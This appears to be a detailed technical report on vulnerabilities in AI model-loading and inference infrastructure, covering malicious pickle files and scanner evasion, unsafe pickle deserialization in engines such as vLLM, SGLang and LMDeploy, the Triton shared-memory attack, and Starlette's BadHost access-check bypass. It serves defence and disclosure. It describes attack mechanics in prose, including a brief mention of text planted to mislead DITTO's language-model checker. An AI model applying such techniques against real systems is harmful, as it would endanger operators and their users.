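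Such a list can't be complete. Python has many functions that can run a command indirectly, and every installed library adds more. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, it missed nine malicious files. Five used functions that weren't on its list, and three loaded the harmful part from somewhere else at run time. The last had a STOP instruction partway through, where ModelScan stopped reading. (Python would normally stop there too, so that file needs a second malicious program to set it off.)

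Even a complete list would only help if the scanner read each file exactly as the loader does. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) disclosed three flaws in PickleScan, two of which come from this kind of mismatch:

- PickleScan chose how to read a file by its extension. According to JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025), an ordinary pickle file with a PyTorch extension could therefore pass as safe.
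- PyTorch ignores checksum errors in an archive, so it could load malicious code from a damaged archive that had defeated the scanner, as SC Media reports.
- PickleScan looked for exact module names. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-10157 (GCVE-0-2025-10157)* (2025) explains that an attacker could use a submodule of a forbidden module instead.

Version 0.0.31 fixed these flaws, but similar ones keep appearing. Qin and colleagues tried seven malicious files in unusual packaging on PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, and none of the three tools could analyse any of them. An operator who rejects every file a scanner can't read would still have blocked them. The researchers also built two files that change one of Python's internal tables during loading, so that the dangerous function's name never appears as an import. ModelScan read both and reported nothing wrong.

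Scanners that look only at names also produce false alarms. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in the same survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and used `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Attackers use `getattr` too, so a scanner has to check what the file does with it.

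### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

PyTorch's restricted loader uses one list of permitted functions for all libraries. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate list for each library. A file that is supposed to contain a flair model needs only the functions that rebuild a flair model, and a program can work out most of these from flair's source code.

PickleBall keeps two lists: things a file may import, and functions it may call. It fills them as follows:

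1. Put the library's model class in a queue.
2. Take a class from the queue. If it has its own method for rebuilding objects, add the function which that method names to both lists, and queue the types of the function's arguments.
3. If it has no such method, add the class to the import list only, and queue its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty.

Suppose a class called Model has one attribute, a Tensor, and Python rebuilds a Tensor by calling `read_weights_to_tensor`. Apart from basic types such as text, a file may then import only Model and `read_weights_to_tensor`, and may call only the latter. Keeping separate lists of permitted imports and calls matters more for real libraries such as YOLOv11, for which PickleBall permits 1,816 imports but only 61 function calls.

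The analysis can miss things, because Python lets a program attach new attributes to an object at any time. When a file refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall therefore substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. In 12 flair models, the missing items were training records that the models never used, so the models worked normally. Writing the lists for a library took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing them added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading.

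For the test, Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and used 84 malicious files. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of these files on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. They counted PickleBall as successful on a harmless model only if the model loaded and produced the same output for a test input as it did with ordinary pickle.

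| Tool | Harmless models accepted | Malicious files stopped |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 201 of 252 (79.8%) | 84 of 84 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 |
| ModelTracer | 252 (100%) | 44 |

Casey and colleagues used ModelTracer for their survey. It monitors network connections, new programs and changes to file permissions, but not ordinary reading and writing of files, which is why it missed 40 malicious files here. Their survey may have missed some as well. They checked 383 random files by hand and found no malicious ones, but a sample of that size would more likely than not contain none even if the tool had missed twenty.

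PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's loader comes entirely from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11. PyTorch's loader loaded none of their 95 models, and PickleBall loaded 46. For the other twelve libraries, PyTorch's loader loaded every model and PickleBall failed on two. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on which libraries were tested and how many models came from each. YOLOv11 accounts for 51 of the 252 models, and PickleBall loaded only 15 of those, mostly because module names in the files are inconsistent. The four libraries handle tasks such as image recognition, speech processing and text labelling, so someone who serves only large language models would probably gain little from PickleBall.

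It also isn't fully automatic yet. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis tool couldn't handle some Python syntax.

Both loaders stopped all 84 files, but an attacker might still get past either one by combining permitted functions in a harmful way, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no example. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) have since reported test files that evaded ten scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader.

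Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so it would approve an attacker's functions if the attacker had tampered with the library. This is true, but a tampered library can run the attacker's code as soon as a program imports it, before the program opens any model file, and no model loader could prevent that.

### Classifying files and rebuilding them

SafePickle, from Ohayon and colleagues, uses machine learning to recognise malicious files. It lists a file's pickle instructions without running them, and counts how often each of the 68 possible instructions appears. If instruction *i* appears nᵢ times, its frequency is

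fᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₆₈)

A classifier then learns from labelled examples which sets of frequencies tend to belong to malicious files. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Classifying a file takes less than a millisecond.

SafePickle's obvious weakness is that it ignores which functions a file calls. A file that prints "hello" and a file that runs an operating system command can have the same instruction frequencies. The method has to rely on malicious files having an unusual mix of instructions, perhaps because many are short scripts and not real models. An attacker could add a harmful call to a large, genuine model, where a few extra instructions would barely change the frequencies. Ohayon and colleagues leave tests against this kind of manipulation to future work.

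*Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) describes a loader that treats every file as malicious, as some email filters do with attachments, instead of trying to detect which files are. It checks each function call and its arguments against a set of rules. If a call is forbidden, the loader skips it and builds the rest of the model, whereas an ordinary restricted loader stops at the first forbidden import. The loader then saves the result as a new file in pickle or safetensors format.

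DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, simulates loading a model without carrying out any risky steps. It then uses a language model to check whether the steps that involve suspicious functions look like the normal rebuilding of a model.

The tools were tested on quite different files, so their scores aren't directly comparable:

| Tool | Harmless files | Malicious files | Source of the malicious files |
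|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 252, from libraries with their own model classes | 84 | 82 from earlier searches, 2 made for the test |
| SafePickle | 648, from Hugging Face | 79 | Hugging Face, labelled by reading reconstructed code |
| File rebuilding | 129 standard PyTorch models | 61 | The search in *Models Are Codes* |
| DITTO | 959 | 92 | 83 from PickleBall's set, 9 made to evade scanners |

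Many of the malicious files in these studies come from the same small pool, so good results across several studies are weaker evidence than they seem. The labels aren't perfect either. Qin and colleagues ran one of PickleBall's "malicious" files in a sandbox and concluded that it was harmless.

The rebuilding method loaded all 129 harmless models and blocked the harmful code in all 61 malicious files, as did two ordinary restricted loaders. Unlike those loaders, it could also rebuild 19 of the malicious files into something that loads, which could be useful if an attacker has inserted code into a good model. However, Gilkarov and Dubin checked only that the rebuilt files loaded, not that the models gave correct answers, and an attacker could have changed the weights too.

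Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.01% for SafePickle on their own data, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. SafePickle's listed rates match catching 14 of 16 malicious files and raising 4 false alarms on 130 harmless ones, which gives an F1 score of 82% for detecting malicious files. The 90.01% appears only after averaging this with the score for recognising harmless files, and the scanners' scores aren't averaged this way. SafePickle still leads by 82% to 63% on malicious files, but the test included only 16 of them.

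They also trained SafePickle on their own data and tested it on PickleBall's. It caught 93% of the malicious files but accepted only 60.8% of the harmless ones. The paper reports an F1 score of 81.22% for this test, higher than PickleBall's 76.09%, but the listed rates give an F1 score of about 59%. I would therefore disregard the claim that SafePickle beats PickleBall.

It did best on files built or chosen to defeat scanners, catching all nine evasive test files and all five malware samples. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of the five malware samples.

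In the same paper, Ohayon and colleagues found that ModelScan raised an alarm on every harmless file in PickleBall's collection, whereas Kellas and colleagues had measured a false-alarm rate of 6.3% for the same tool on nearly the same files. The two groups must have used different versions or settings, or counted different things as an alarm.

DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it could read, but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. DITTO is slower, at about four seconds per file, and its accuracy depends on the language model it uses. It missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, but this is only weak evidence that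 DITTO can resist them.

### How many alarms are real

Malicious files are rare, so even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company scans 100,000 pickle files, of which 0.1% are malicious, close to the 14 in 12,973 that Casey and colleagues found. If its scanner performs as ModelScan did in the PickleBall test, catching 89.3% of malicious files and flagging 6.3% of harmless ones, it will flag about 89 malicious files and 6,300 harmless ones.

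| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 89 | 6,294 |

Of the 6,383 alarms, 89 are real, or about one in 72. With DITTO's rates, about one in eight would be real. The share in the survey itself was slightly higher, at 14 of 86, because its tool flagged only 0.56% of harmless files.

The scan is still useful, because a file that passes has roughly a one in 8,500 chance of being malicious, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. False alarms also tend to come in groups, so someone who understands why one YOLO model triggers the scanner can check the others quickly. The bigger danger is that a user who has seen dozens of false alarms is likely to ignore a correct warning. According to Ohayon and colleagues, about 98% of the files that Hugging Face marks as unsafe are false alarms.

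### Scanning pickle files or refusing them

Scanning pickle files instead of banning them makes sense for Hugging Face, because it hosts a huge number of old ones that people still use, and a ban would break a lot of software. Its *Hub documentation* says the company built PickleScan and added outside scanners to protect users. Gilkarov and Dubin note that Hugging Face labels suspicious files but still lets users download them.

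Some developers also need features of pickle that safetensors lacks. Casey and colleagues point out that safetensors can't store a model's architecture or training state, which matters to someone who wants to resume training or share an unusual kind of model. This limitation matters much less for inference, because the engine usually has its own code for the architecture and doesn't need the training state.

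Refusing pickle therefore seems the better policy for most operators of inference servers. Few new popular repositories contain it, and the major open language models already come in safetensors. Accepting only safetensors also spares operators from sorting through thousands of false alarms.

Old models that exist only as pickle files need converting first. PyTorch's restricted loader should be able to open the files in about 85% of the popular pickle-only repositories, and the operator can then save the weights as safetensors. The rest need either a custom list like PickleBall's or someone to read the file's instructions. Scanning is a useful extra check at this stage. The conversion should run on a temporary machine with no credentials or network access, and the operator should discard that machine after each model so that a malicious file can't tamper with the next one.

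## Code reviews of the messages between engine processes

An operator who accepts only safetensors files may still be using pickle between the engine's processes. These processes constantly send each other tasks, results and parts of the KV cache, and many engines have used pickle for these messages because it saves programmers from describing each object first. A process that unpickles network messages will run code sent by anyone who can reach it, and nobody can scan the message first, whereas a malicious model file does no harm until someone loads it.

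### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, a company that sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, were reading the code of Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its language models, when they noticed a call to `recv_pyobj()`. This function in ZeroMQ's Python library waits for a message, deserializes it with pickle and returns the resulting object. The call is a small convenience for the programmer and looks harmless, since "pyobj" is just short for "Python object". According to the researchers, documentation rarely warns about it.

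Llama Stack received these messages through a network socket without requiring a password or key, so anyone who could connect could run code by sending a single message. Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024, and the flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2024-50050.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found it in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft. They published the whole series in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. They say the pattern spread because developers copied code from one project to another. SGLang's vulnerable file starts with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server took code from both vLLM and SGLang.

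SGLang's developers copied the code, as they acknowledge at the top of the file. Oligo Security does not report any copying for TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently. A search for copied files would find the SGLang flaw, but finding all the flaws would require a search for every place where a program unpickles network data.

The vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-30165, was also harder to exploit than the shared name suggests. It affected deployments that split one model across several machines. The secondary machines connected to the primary one and unpickled whatever it sent, so an attacker could not just connect to them and send a message. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an attacker would first have to take over the primary machine or redirect its traffic. One way to redirect traffic is ARP poisoning, in which a machine on the local network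 falsely claims another machine's address. The flaw's severity score is 8.0, while most of the flaws below score 9.8.

### How the projects repaired it

| Project | Repair | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | JSON instead of pickle | Send false but well-formed messages |
| Modular Max Server | msgpack instead of pickle | Send false but well-formed messages |
| TensorRT-LLM | HMAC check on each message | Run code, after obtaining the key |
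| vLLM | New engine by default, old one left as it was | Run code where the old engine is still in use |

JSON can hold text, numbers, lists and dictionaries, and msgpack stores much the same things in a compact binary form. Like safetensors, neither format has an instruction for calling a function, so both rule out code execution. But neither verifies who sent a message. If the socket stays open to the network, a stranger can still submit tasks or tell the engine to discard data it needs.

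Plain data can also crash a program that does not expect it. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes one such bug in vLLM. On servers that shared a cache through the add-on LMCache, a single request with a malformed value in one field could crash the engine. The bug did not let attackers run code, and its severity score was 6.5. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.30.0 in September 2026.

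An HMAC, or hash-based message authentication code, deals with the sender instead. The processes share a secret key *k*. The sender of a message *m* computes a short tag

t = HMAC(k, m)

and sends it along with the message. The receiver computes the tag again from the message it got and rejects the message if the two differ. Someone without the key can't produce a valid tag, so the receiver can safely refuse to unpickle anything from a stranger, provided it checks the tag first. BeyondMachines gives 0.18.2 as the TensorRT-LLM version that introduced this check.

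NVIDIA's approach lets developers keep their existing messages instead of describing each type in a new format, but it still uses pickle to load any message that passes the check. Every process that sends messages needs the key, so an attacker who takes over one of them can run code on the others. An HMAC also doesn't encrypt messages, and on its own it doesn't stop an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again.

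Oligo Security lists the vLLM flaw as fixed because vLLM replaced the vulnerable engine, V0, with a safe one, V1. But vLLM's developers wrote in their advisory that they had decided not to fix the flaw, because V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, a repair would have been invasive, and they did not expect many people to spread a model over several machines in this way. They advised anyone who did to use a secure network. The database entry lists versions 0.5.2 to 0.9.2 as affected, so operators of 0.8 and 0.9 were safe only if they had not switched V0 back on.

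This was a reasonable use of the developers' time, but an operator who sees "fixed" in a summary would not learn that the repair depended on a setting. In November 2025, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

### The same mistake in 2026

On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported two more flaws of this kind in SGLang. The first, CVE-2026-3059, was in the part that serves image-generation models. When an operator starts this server, it also starts a broker, a helper process that accepts batches of jobs over ZeroMQ. The broker listened on every network interface, on the port one above the web server's, and unpickled each message on arrival. The code caught errors, but only after pickle had finished running the message's instructions.

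SGLang had a setting called `broker_host` that appeared to control which address the broker listened on, but the code ignored it. An operator who had set it to the local machine could reasonably have thought the broker was safe. SGLang's developers added the vulnerable code on 5 November 2025, six months after the vLLM flaw was disclosed.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-3060, was in a feature that separately runs the model's encoders, the parts that turn images and other media into numbers. Different developers maintain that code, and they had made the same mistake. Neither flaw affects an ordinary text-only SGLang server, because the operator has to turn these features on. Stepansky counted more than twenty places in SGLang that call pickle's loading function. One of these calls, in a script that replays crash records, received its own number, CVE-2026-3989, because a malicious record could run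 code on the machine of the person investigating the crash.

SGLang's maintainers did not reply to the report, so Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC wrote a patch. It made the broker listen only on the local machine by default and switched the messages to msgpack. To keep older components working, the patch fell back to pickle whenever a message was not valid msgpack. An attacker could trigger the fallback by sending pickle, so nearly all the protection came from restricting the broker to the local machine. Stepansky considered this acceptable as a temporary measure. CERT/CC now lists SGLang 0.5.10 as the version that fixes all three flaws.

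Antiproof independently found the broker flaw and reported it on 10 March, the day before Orca published its account. It reported three other ways to run code at the same time. When CERT/CC published those three on 15 May, the maintainers had not responded and there was no patch. Two teams found the broker flaw within weeks of each other, which suggests that it was not hard to find, although Orca knew of no attacks that used it.

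In July CERT/CC described another SGLang flaw, CVE-2026-14890. Some large models consist of many smaller networks called experts, which an engine can distribute over several GPUs, and SGLang has a backup system for this arrangement. The backup system opened a ZeroMQ socket to the network and unpickled what it received. Sources disagree about whether a patch exists. thenote.app's *VU#326070*, a summary of the CERT/CC note, lists no patch and no reply from the maintainers, while Action1's *CVE-2026-14890*, from a company that sells patching software, lists a patch as available. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists versions through 0.5.14 as affected. An operator should at least upgrade past that version and leave the backup feature off unless SGLang's release notes confirm the fix.

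In KTransformers, another inference engine, a flaw seems to have persisted beyond the versions listed in its first vulnerability record. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), from April, describes a scheduler that listened on all interfaces and unpickled messages in versions up to 0.5.3. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) described what appears to be the same socket, still vulnerable in 0.6.3. An operator who read the first entry and upgraded to 0.6.1 would have thought the problem was solved, and an automated tool that compares version numbers would not have flagged it. The second entry lists a commit (a single change to the source code) as the fix.

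LightLLM's developers made the same mistake with WebSocket, a protocol for continuous exchange between a web client and a server, instead of ZeroMQ. Their engine can split its work between machines that read the prompt (the prefill stage) and machines that generate the answer (the decode stage). According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), the machine coordinating the two accepted WebSocket connections and passed the data straight to pickle. In March a contributor proposed replacing pickle with JSON (lucrbvi, *fix*, 2026), but the change was still waiting for approval in May. In September OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) recorded a second WebSocket flaw of the same kind in LightLLM's configuration server. It affects every version up to 1.2.0, and the entry lists no fixed version.

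LMDeploy's flaw, CVE-2026-76850, is the most instructive of these because the vulnerable socket did not wait for connections. LMDeploy can also separate prefill from decode, and its engines need to tell each other when they may free parts of the KV cache. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sends a web request asking the engine to connect to a partner, and supplies the partner's address.
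2. The engine connects to that address, which belongs to the attacker.
3. The attacker's machine sends a pickled message.
4. The engine unpickles the message, which runs the attacker's code, and only then checks whether it is the expected type.

A firewall that blocks incoming connections to ZeroMQ ports would not have stopped this, because the engine made the connection itself. The web server required no key unless the operator had set one. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* adds that ZeroMQ's own authentication would not have stopped it either, since the engine would have authenticated itself to whatever address the request named. LMDeploy 0.16.0, released on 19 August 2026, three weeks after the report, uses JSON and checks that each message has the expected fields. The engine skips malformed messages, so one bad message can't shut down the connection.

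Most of these flaws score 9.8, or 9.3 under the newer CVSS version 4, but those scores are calculated on the assumption that the vulnerable feature is turned on. It is more useful for an operator to know which feature to look for and whether a fix exists.

| Flaw | Feature that exposes it | Affected versions | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 | Image generation | 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 | 0.5.10 |
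| SGLang, CVE-2026-3060 | Separate encoders | Before 0.5.10 | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Backup of experts | Up to 0.5.14 | Sources conflict |
| KTransformers, CVE-2026-63767 | Scheduler server | Up to 0.6.3 | Commit def0f93 |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | Separate prefill and decode | 0.9.2 to before 0.16.0 | 0.16.0 |
| LightLLM, CVE-2026-26220 | Separate prefill and decode | Up to 1.1.0 | Proposed change, unmerged in May |
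| LightLLM, CVE-2026-90919 | Configuration server | Up to 1.2.0 | None listed |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Standalone cache server | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | 0.5.6 |

Many of these features divide the work of one model among several processes or machines. Developers have added them quickly because they make large models cheaper to run, and each feature needs a new channel for messages. This probably explains why the mistake kept returning after ShadowMQ made it widely known, since repairing the old channels did not affect the new ones.

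### How msgpack led back to pickle in LMCache

LMCache stores KV caches so that several engines can reuse them. It can run inside a vLLM process or as a separate server that engines reach over ZeroMQ. Its messages use msgpack, so a reviewer who checked only the format's name might not have examined them further.

Msgpack has a fixed set of basic types and lets programmers define extension types for anything else. An extension consists of a number that identifies the type and a string of bytes. Msgpack does not interpret the bytes itself; the program supplies a function to do so, and that function can do anything.

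LMCache's engines needed to send the server a description of memory on a GPU, which is not one of msgpack's basic types. The developers defined an extension for it, numbered 1, and wrote a function that passed the bytes to pickle. An attacker could therefore put a malicious pickle inside a valid msgpack message. According to The Hacker News, the server unpickled the contents while still reading the message's arguments, before it had checked the message's type. Any code in the pickle ran with the privileges of the LMCache process, which in the project's official containers meant root, the account with full control inside the container.

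Yuval Moravchick of the security company JFrog found the flaw, which JFrog disclosed on 7 October 2026, before a fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) records that version 0.5.6 fixed it nine days later. That version accepts only types on a permitted list, no longer calls pickle, and runs its containers under an account with fewer privileges. It also changes the message format, so operators should update LMCache on the engines and the server together.

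Both CERT/CC's patch for SGLang and the original LMCache code used msgpack, though in different ways, and both let a sender choose to have pickle read the message. Anyone reviewing such a repair therefore has to follow every branch of the decoding code, including fallbacks and extensions, to see where the bytes end up, rather than only confirm that the program uses a safe format.

### Attacks that need no pickle

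Removing pickle would still leave other weaknesses in how engine processes communicate. One example is Triton, an NVIDIA inference server that runs models from many frameworks. Its Python backend, which runs models written in Python, is split into two processes. One, written in C++, handles requests, and the other loads and executes the model. They exchange data through shared memory rather than a network port. Shared memory is a region of the machine's memory that more than one process can open by name.

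Any process that knows the region's name can ask to open it, so the design relies partly on keeping the name secret. It contains a long random identifier that nobody could guess. In Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, researchers at a cloud security company describe how an outsider could nevertheless obtain the name and use it:

1. The attacker sends an unusually large request. The backend fails to find enough memory for it and returns an error message, which includes the full name of its private region.
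2. Triton has a public feature that lets clients place their input in shared memory, to avoid sending large arrays over the network. The client registers a region by giving Triton its name. The attacker registers the private region.
3. Triton does not check whether the region belongs to a client, so it accepts the name.
4. The attacker sends ordinary inference requests that use the region for input or output. Triton reads from the private memory when the region serves as input, and writes to it when it serves as output.
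5. The private memory holds the messages between the two processes, along with pointers, which are values that tell a program where in memory to find something. By changing them, an attacker can make the backend access memory outside the region or process forged messages.

Wiz explained how an attacker could read and change the backend's memory, but withheld the details of the last step, which it concluded could lead to remote code execution. Readers therefore have to trust Wiz on that step. NVIDIA assigned three CVE numbers and published a fix in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025, less than three months after receiving the report.

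An error message contained too much detail, and a feature for improving speed didn't check a name. Neither weakness looks especially serious by itself, and a reviewer who examined only one could easily have given it a low priority.

A more traditional kind of error affected llama.cpp, an engine written in C and C++ that many people use to run models on their own computers. It includes an optional program called the RPC server, which lets one machine do part of another's computation. Clients send the server instructions about tensors, the arrays of numbers a model operates on, and these instructions include positions in the server's memory. The server's code must check every position because C++ does not do so automatically.

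One of the instructions copies one tensor into another. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the server skipped its check if the destination tensor had no elements. The server still made the copy, although skipping the check may have seemed harmless because an empty tensor takes up no space. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), a client could also request the starting addresses of the server's memory buffers and use them to work out which position to give to overwrite something important. The RPC server has no authentication. VulnCheck disclosed the flaw on 26 November 2026, two days after the release of a fixed build, b12658, and nobody had reported any attacks.

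The same component had already needed several repairs. In April its developers fixed a flaw that made the server skip its checks if a different field was zero, as described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026). Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) concerns instructions that kept using memory after the server had released it. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) records a complaint that the April fix had left other fields unchecked. GitHub automatically closed the complaint because nobody had responded.

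The November flaw first appeared in build b11450, long after the April fix in b8492, so no review in April could have found it. However, the developers' documentation had called the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and told people never to run it on an open network.

### Who has to protect the internal network

The llama.cpp warning reflects a position that many of these projects share. Their developers regard the messages between processes as internal and expect the operator to keep outsiders away from them. vLLM's security page states this most fully, describing all communication between machines as insecure by default and telling operators to put those machines on an isolated network, with a firewall that admits outsiders only to the web server's port. PyTorch's developers take the same view of their distributed features and also leave the messages unencrypted.

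There is a good case for leaving the protection of these messages to the operator. The processes of one engine exchange large amounts of data many times a second, and checking or encrypting it all takes time. Authentication would also require a way to give every process a key. The operator, unlike the developers, knows which machines belong to the deployment and can block the rest with a few firewall rules. Those rules also protect against undiscovered flaws, which repairing one message format can't do.

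Critics answer that the software should not make an unsafe setup the easiest one. Orca Security based its 9.8 scores partly on SGLang's sockets listening on every interface by default. Oligo Security advises developers to choose a specific interface. It says it found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers, so some operators evidently do not isolate their servers.

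Several projects also made isolation harder than their advice implied. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* reprints an advisory about a link between vLLM and Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines. The link's sockets listened on all interfaces, and operators could not restrict them to a private network. OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) gives a flaw in this link the maximum severity score of 10. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) says that LightLLM blocked operators from binding the vulnerable service to the local machine.

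LMCache's ZeroMQ server had a safer default, listening only on the local machine. But the project's example for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, made the server listen on every network interface, and people tend to copy such examples. LMCache also had a management server that listened on every interface by default and required no login. vuln.today's *Lmcache* notes that anyone who reached it could read the process's environment variables, including any credentials in them.

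A default of "local machine only" protects operators who don't share a cache over a network. Those who do have to make the server reachable from other machines, so they still depend on their firewalls. Besides changing the examples, LMCache 0.5.6 removed pickle, which helps both groups.

CVE-2025-47277 is a good test of the two positions because the operator, vLLM and PyTorch each contributed to it. It affected PyNcclPipe, a vLLM component that transferred KV caches between machines under the old V0 engine. Most of the data went directly between GPUs. Smaller control messages went through TCPStore, a PyTorch service for sharing information among processes, and vLLM unpickled them on arrival.

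vLLM gave operators an option, `--kv-ip`, for the address that this traffic should use. Suppose a server has one connection to the public internet and another to a private network. The operator sets the option to the server's private address, and naturally assumes that only machines on the private network can connect. But as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) explains, TCPStore used the address only when connecting as a client. When acting as a server, it listened on every interface, including the public one, regardless of the setting. Even 127.0.0.1, the address for "this machine only", would not have restricted it.

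Three parties reported the problem independently. vLLM's developers raised it privately with the PyTorch team, who replied that the behaviour was intentional. vLLM then added a workaround that forces TCPStore to listen on the chosen address. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) lists versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 as affected, with a score of 9.8 for the flaw.

| Deployment, with `--kv-ip` set to a private address | From the internet | From the private network |
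|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.8.4, no firewall | Attacker can run code | Attacker can run code |
| vLLM 0.8.4, firewall blocks the port from outside | Blocked | Attacker can run code |
| vLLM 0.8.5, no firewall | Blocked | Attacker can probably still run code |

The second row supports the developers, because vLLM's documentation had told operators to use a secured network, and anyone who did so with a firewall was safe from attacks over the internet. The first row supports the critics, because that operator had followed the advice using the option vLLM provided for the purpose, and the option did not work. The operator could have discovered this only by reading PyTorch's source code or testing the port from outside.

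On balance, the critics have the stronger argument. Developers can fairly ask operators to isolate a network only if the settings for doing so work, and here they did not. PyTorch's reply is consistent with its policy, but it left every other project that uses TCPStore to discover the same problem. vLLM's developers seem to have accepted some responsibility, since they issued an advisory and changed their code when they could have pointed to the documentation.

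Neither side's remedy removes the limit shown in the last column. The workaround changed where the service listened but, as far as the advisory describes it, left pickle in place. Any machine on the private network, including one that an intruder had entered by another route, could then attack the others. vLLM's developers acknowledged the same danger in CVE-2025-30165, where a compromised primary machine could take over all the secondary ones.

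An isolated network also does little against attacks that arrive through the public web server, like those on LMDeploy and Triton. Blocking outgoing connections as well could have stopped the LMDeploy attack, but not the Triton one, because Triton's internal messages never left the machine.

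## Code reviews of web frameworks and gateways

Even if an operator closes every port on an inference server except the one customers use, their requests still reach an API framework. The framework has to work out what each caller is asking for before any access check can allow or refuse it. In January 2026, a reviewer found that a caller could make Starlette, the library FastAPI is built on, produce two different paths for the same request.

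### BadHost: one request with two paths

When a program requests the page /foo from example.com, the first line of the request gives the path, /foo, and the Host header gives the site's name, example.com. Starlette uses the path in the first line to choose the function that handles the request, a step called routing. It also joins the site's name and the path into a full address, `request.url`, which programmers can use in their own code.

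Before version 1.0.1, Starlette did not check the Host header when it joined the parts, although a caller can write anything there. Some characters have a special meaning in a web address. A question mark, for instance, ends the path and begins the query, which carries extra parameters. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) gives a harmless example of the result:

| | Ordinary request | Altered request |
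|---|---|---|
| Path in the first line | /foo | /foo |
| Host header | example.com | example.com/abc?bar= |
| Address after joining | example.com/foo | example.com/abc?bar=/foo |
| Path according to `request.url` | /foo | /abc |
| Path that Starlette uses for routing | /foo | /foo |

In the altered request, the attacker's text replaces the real path, which becomes part of the query. Developers often put access checks in middleware, code that runs on every request before the function that handles it. If the middleware takes the path from `request.url`, it checks /abc, but Starlette then runs the function for /foo. An attacker can therefore bypass the check by replacing /abc with a path that the check allows.

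A single extra character can be enough to bypass an access check. In X41 D-Sec's demonstration, anyone may open the home page, but the admin page is off limits. If the Host header ends in a question mark, the address formed by joining the header to the requested path has no path of its own, because everything after the question mark is read as a query. The check therefore treats a request for the admin page as one for the home page.

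The flaw, CVE-2026-48710, became known as BadHost. A second researcher, nic-lovin, reported it independently in February and describes another consequence in *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*. If an application uses the joined address to decide which file to open, an attacker can make it read files outside the intended folder.

### How an audit of vLLM found a flaw in Starlette

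X41 D-Sec, a security company, found the problem on 27 January while auditing vLLM. OSTIF, a non-profit that organises security audits of open-source software, managed the work. According to OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026), a senior reviewer found the flaw by manual analysis. The reviewer had to follow vLLM's key check into Starlette, because the check looks correct to anyone who assumes that `request.url` contains the path the caller requested.

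X41 D-Sec sent Starlette's maintainer a demonstration on 4 February and received a reply the next day. The maintainer proposed a patch on 1 March but did not release it until 21 May, and X41 D-Sec published its advisory a day later. SecWest's *BadHost* criticises the delay and the lack of a general warning with the release. OSTIF defends the maintainer, noting that many other security reports had arrived at the same time and that thousands of projects would otherwise have had to protect themselves one by one.

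The patched version of Starlette checks the Host header against the format set by web standards. If the header doesn't match, Starlette uses the server's own address instead, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-48710*. OSTIF also recommends that access checks read `request.scope["path"]`, the value Starlette uses for routing. This is the better long-term fix because the check and the router then always use the same path.

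Updating Starlette on the host machine may not be enough. Many AI tools come in containers with their own copy of the library, so operators have to rebuild those containers too.

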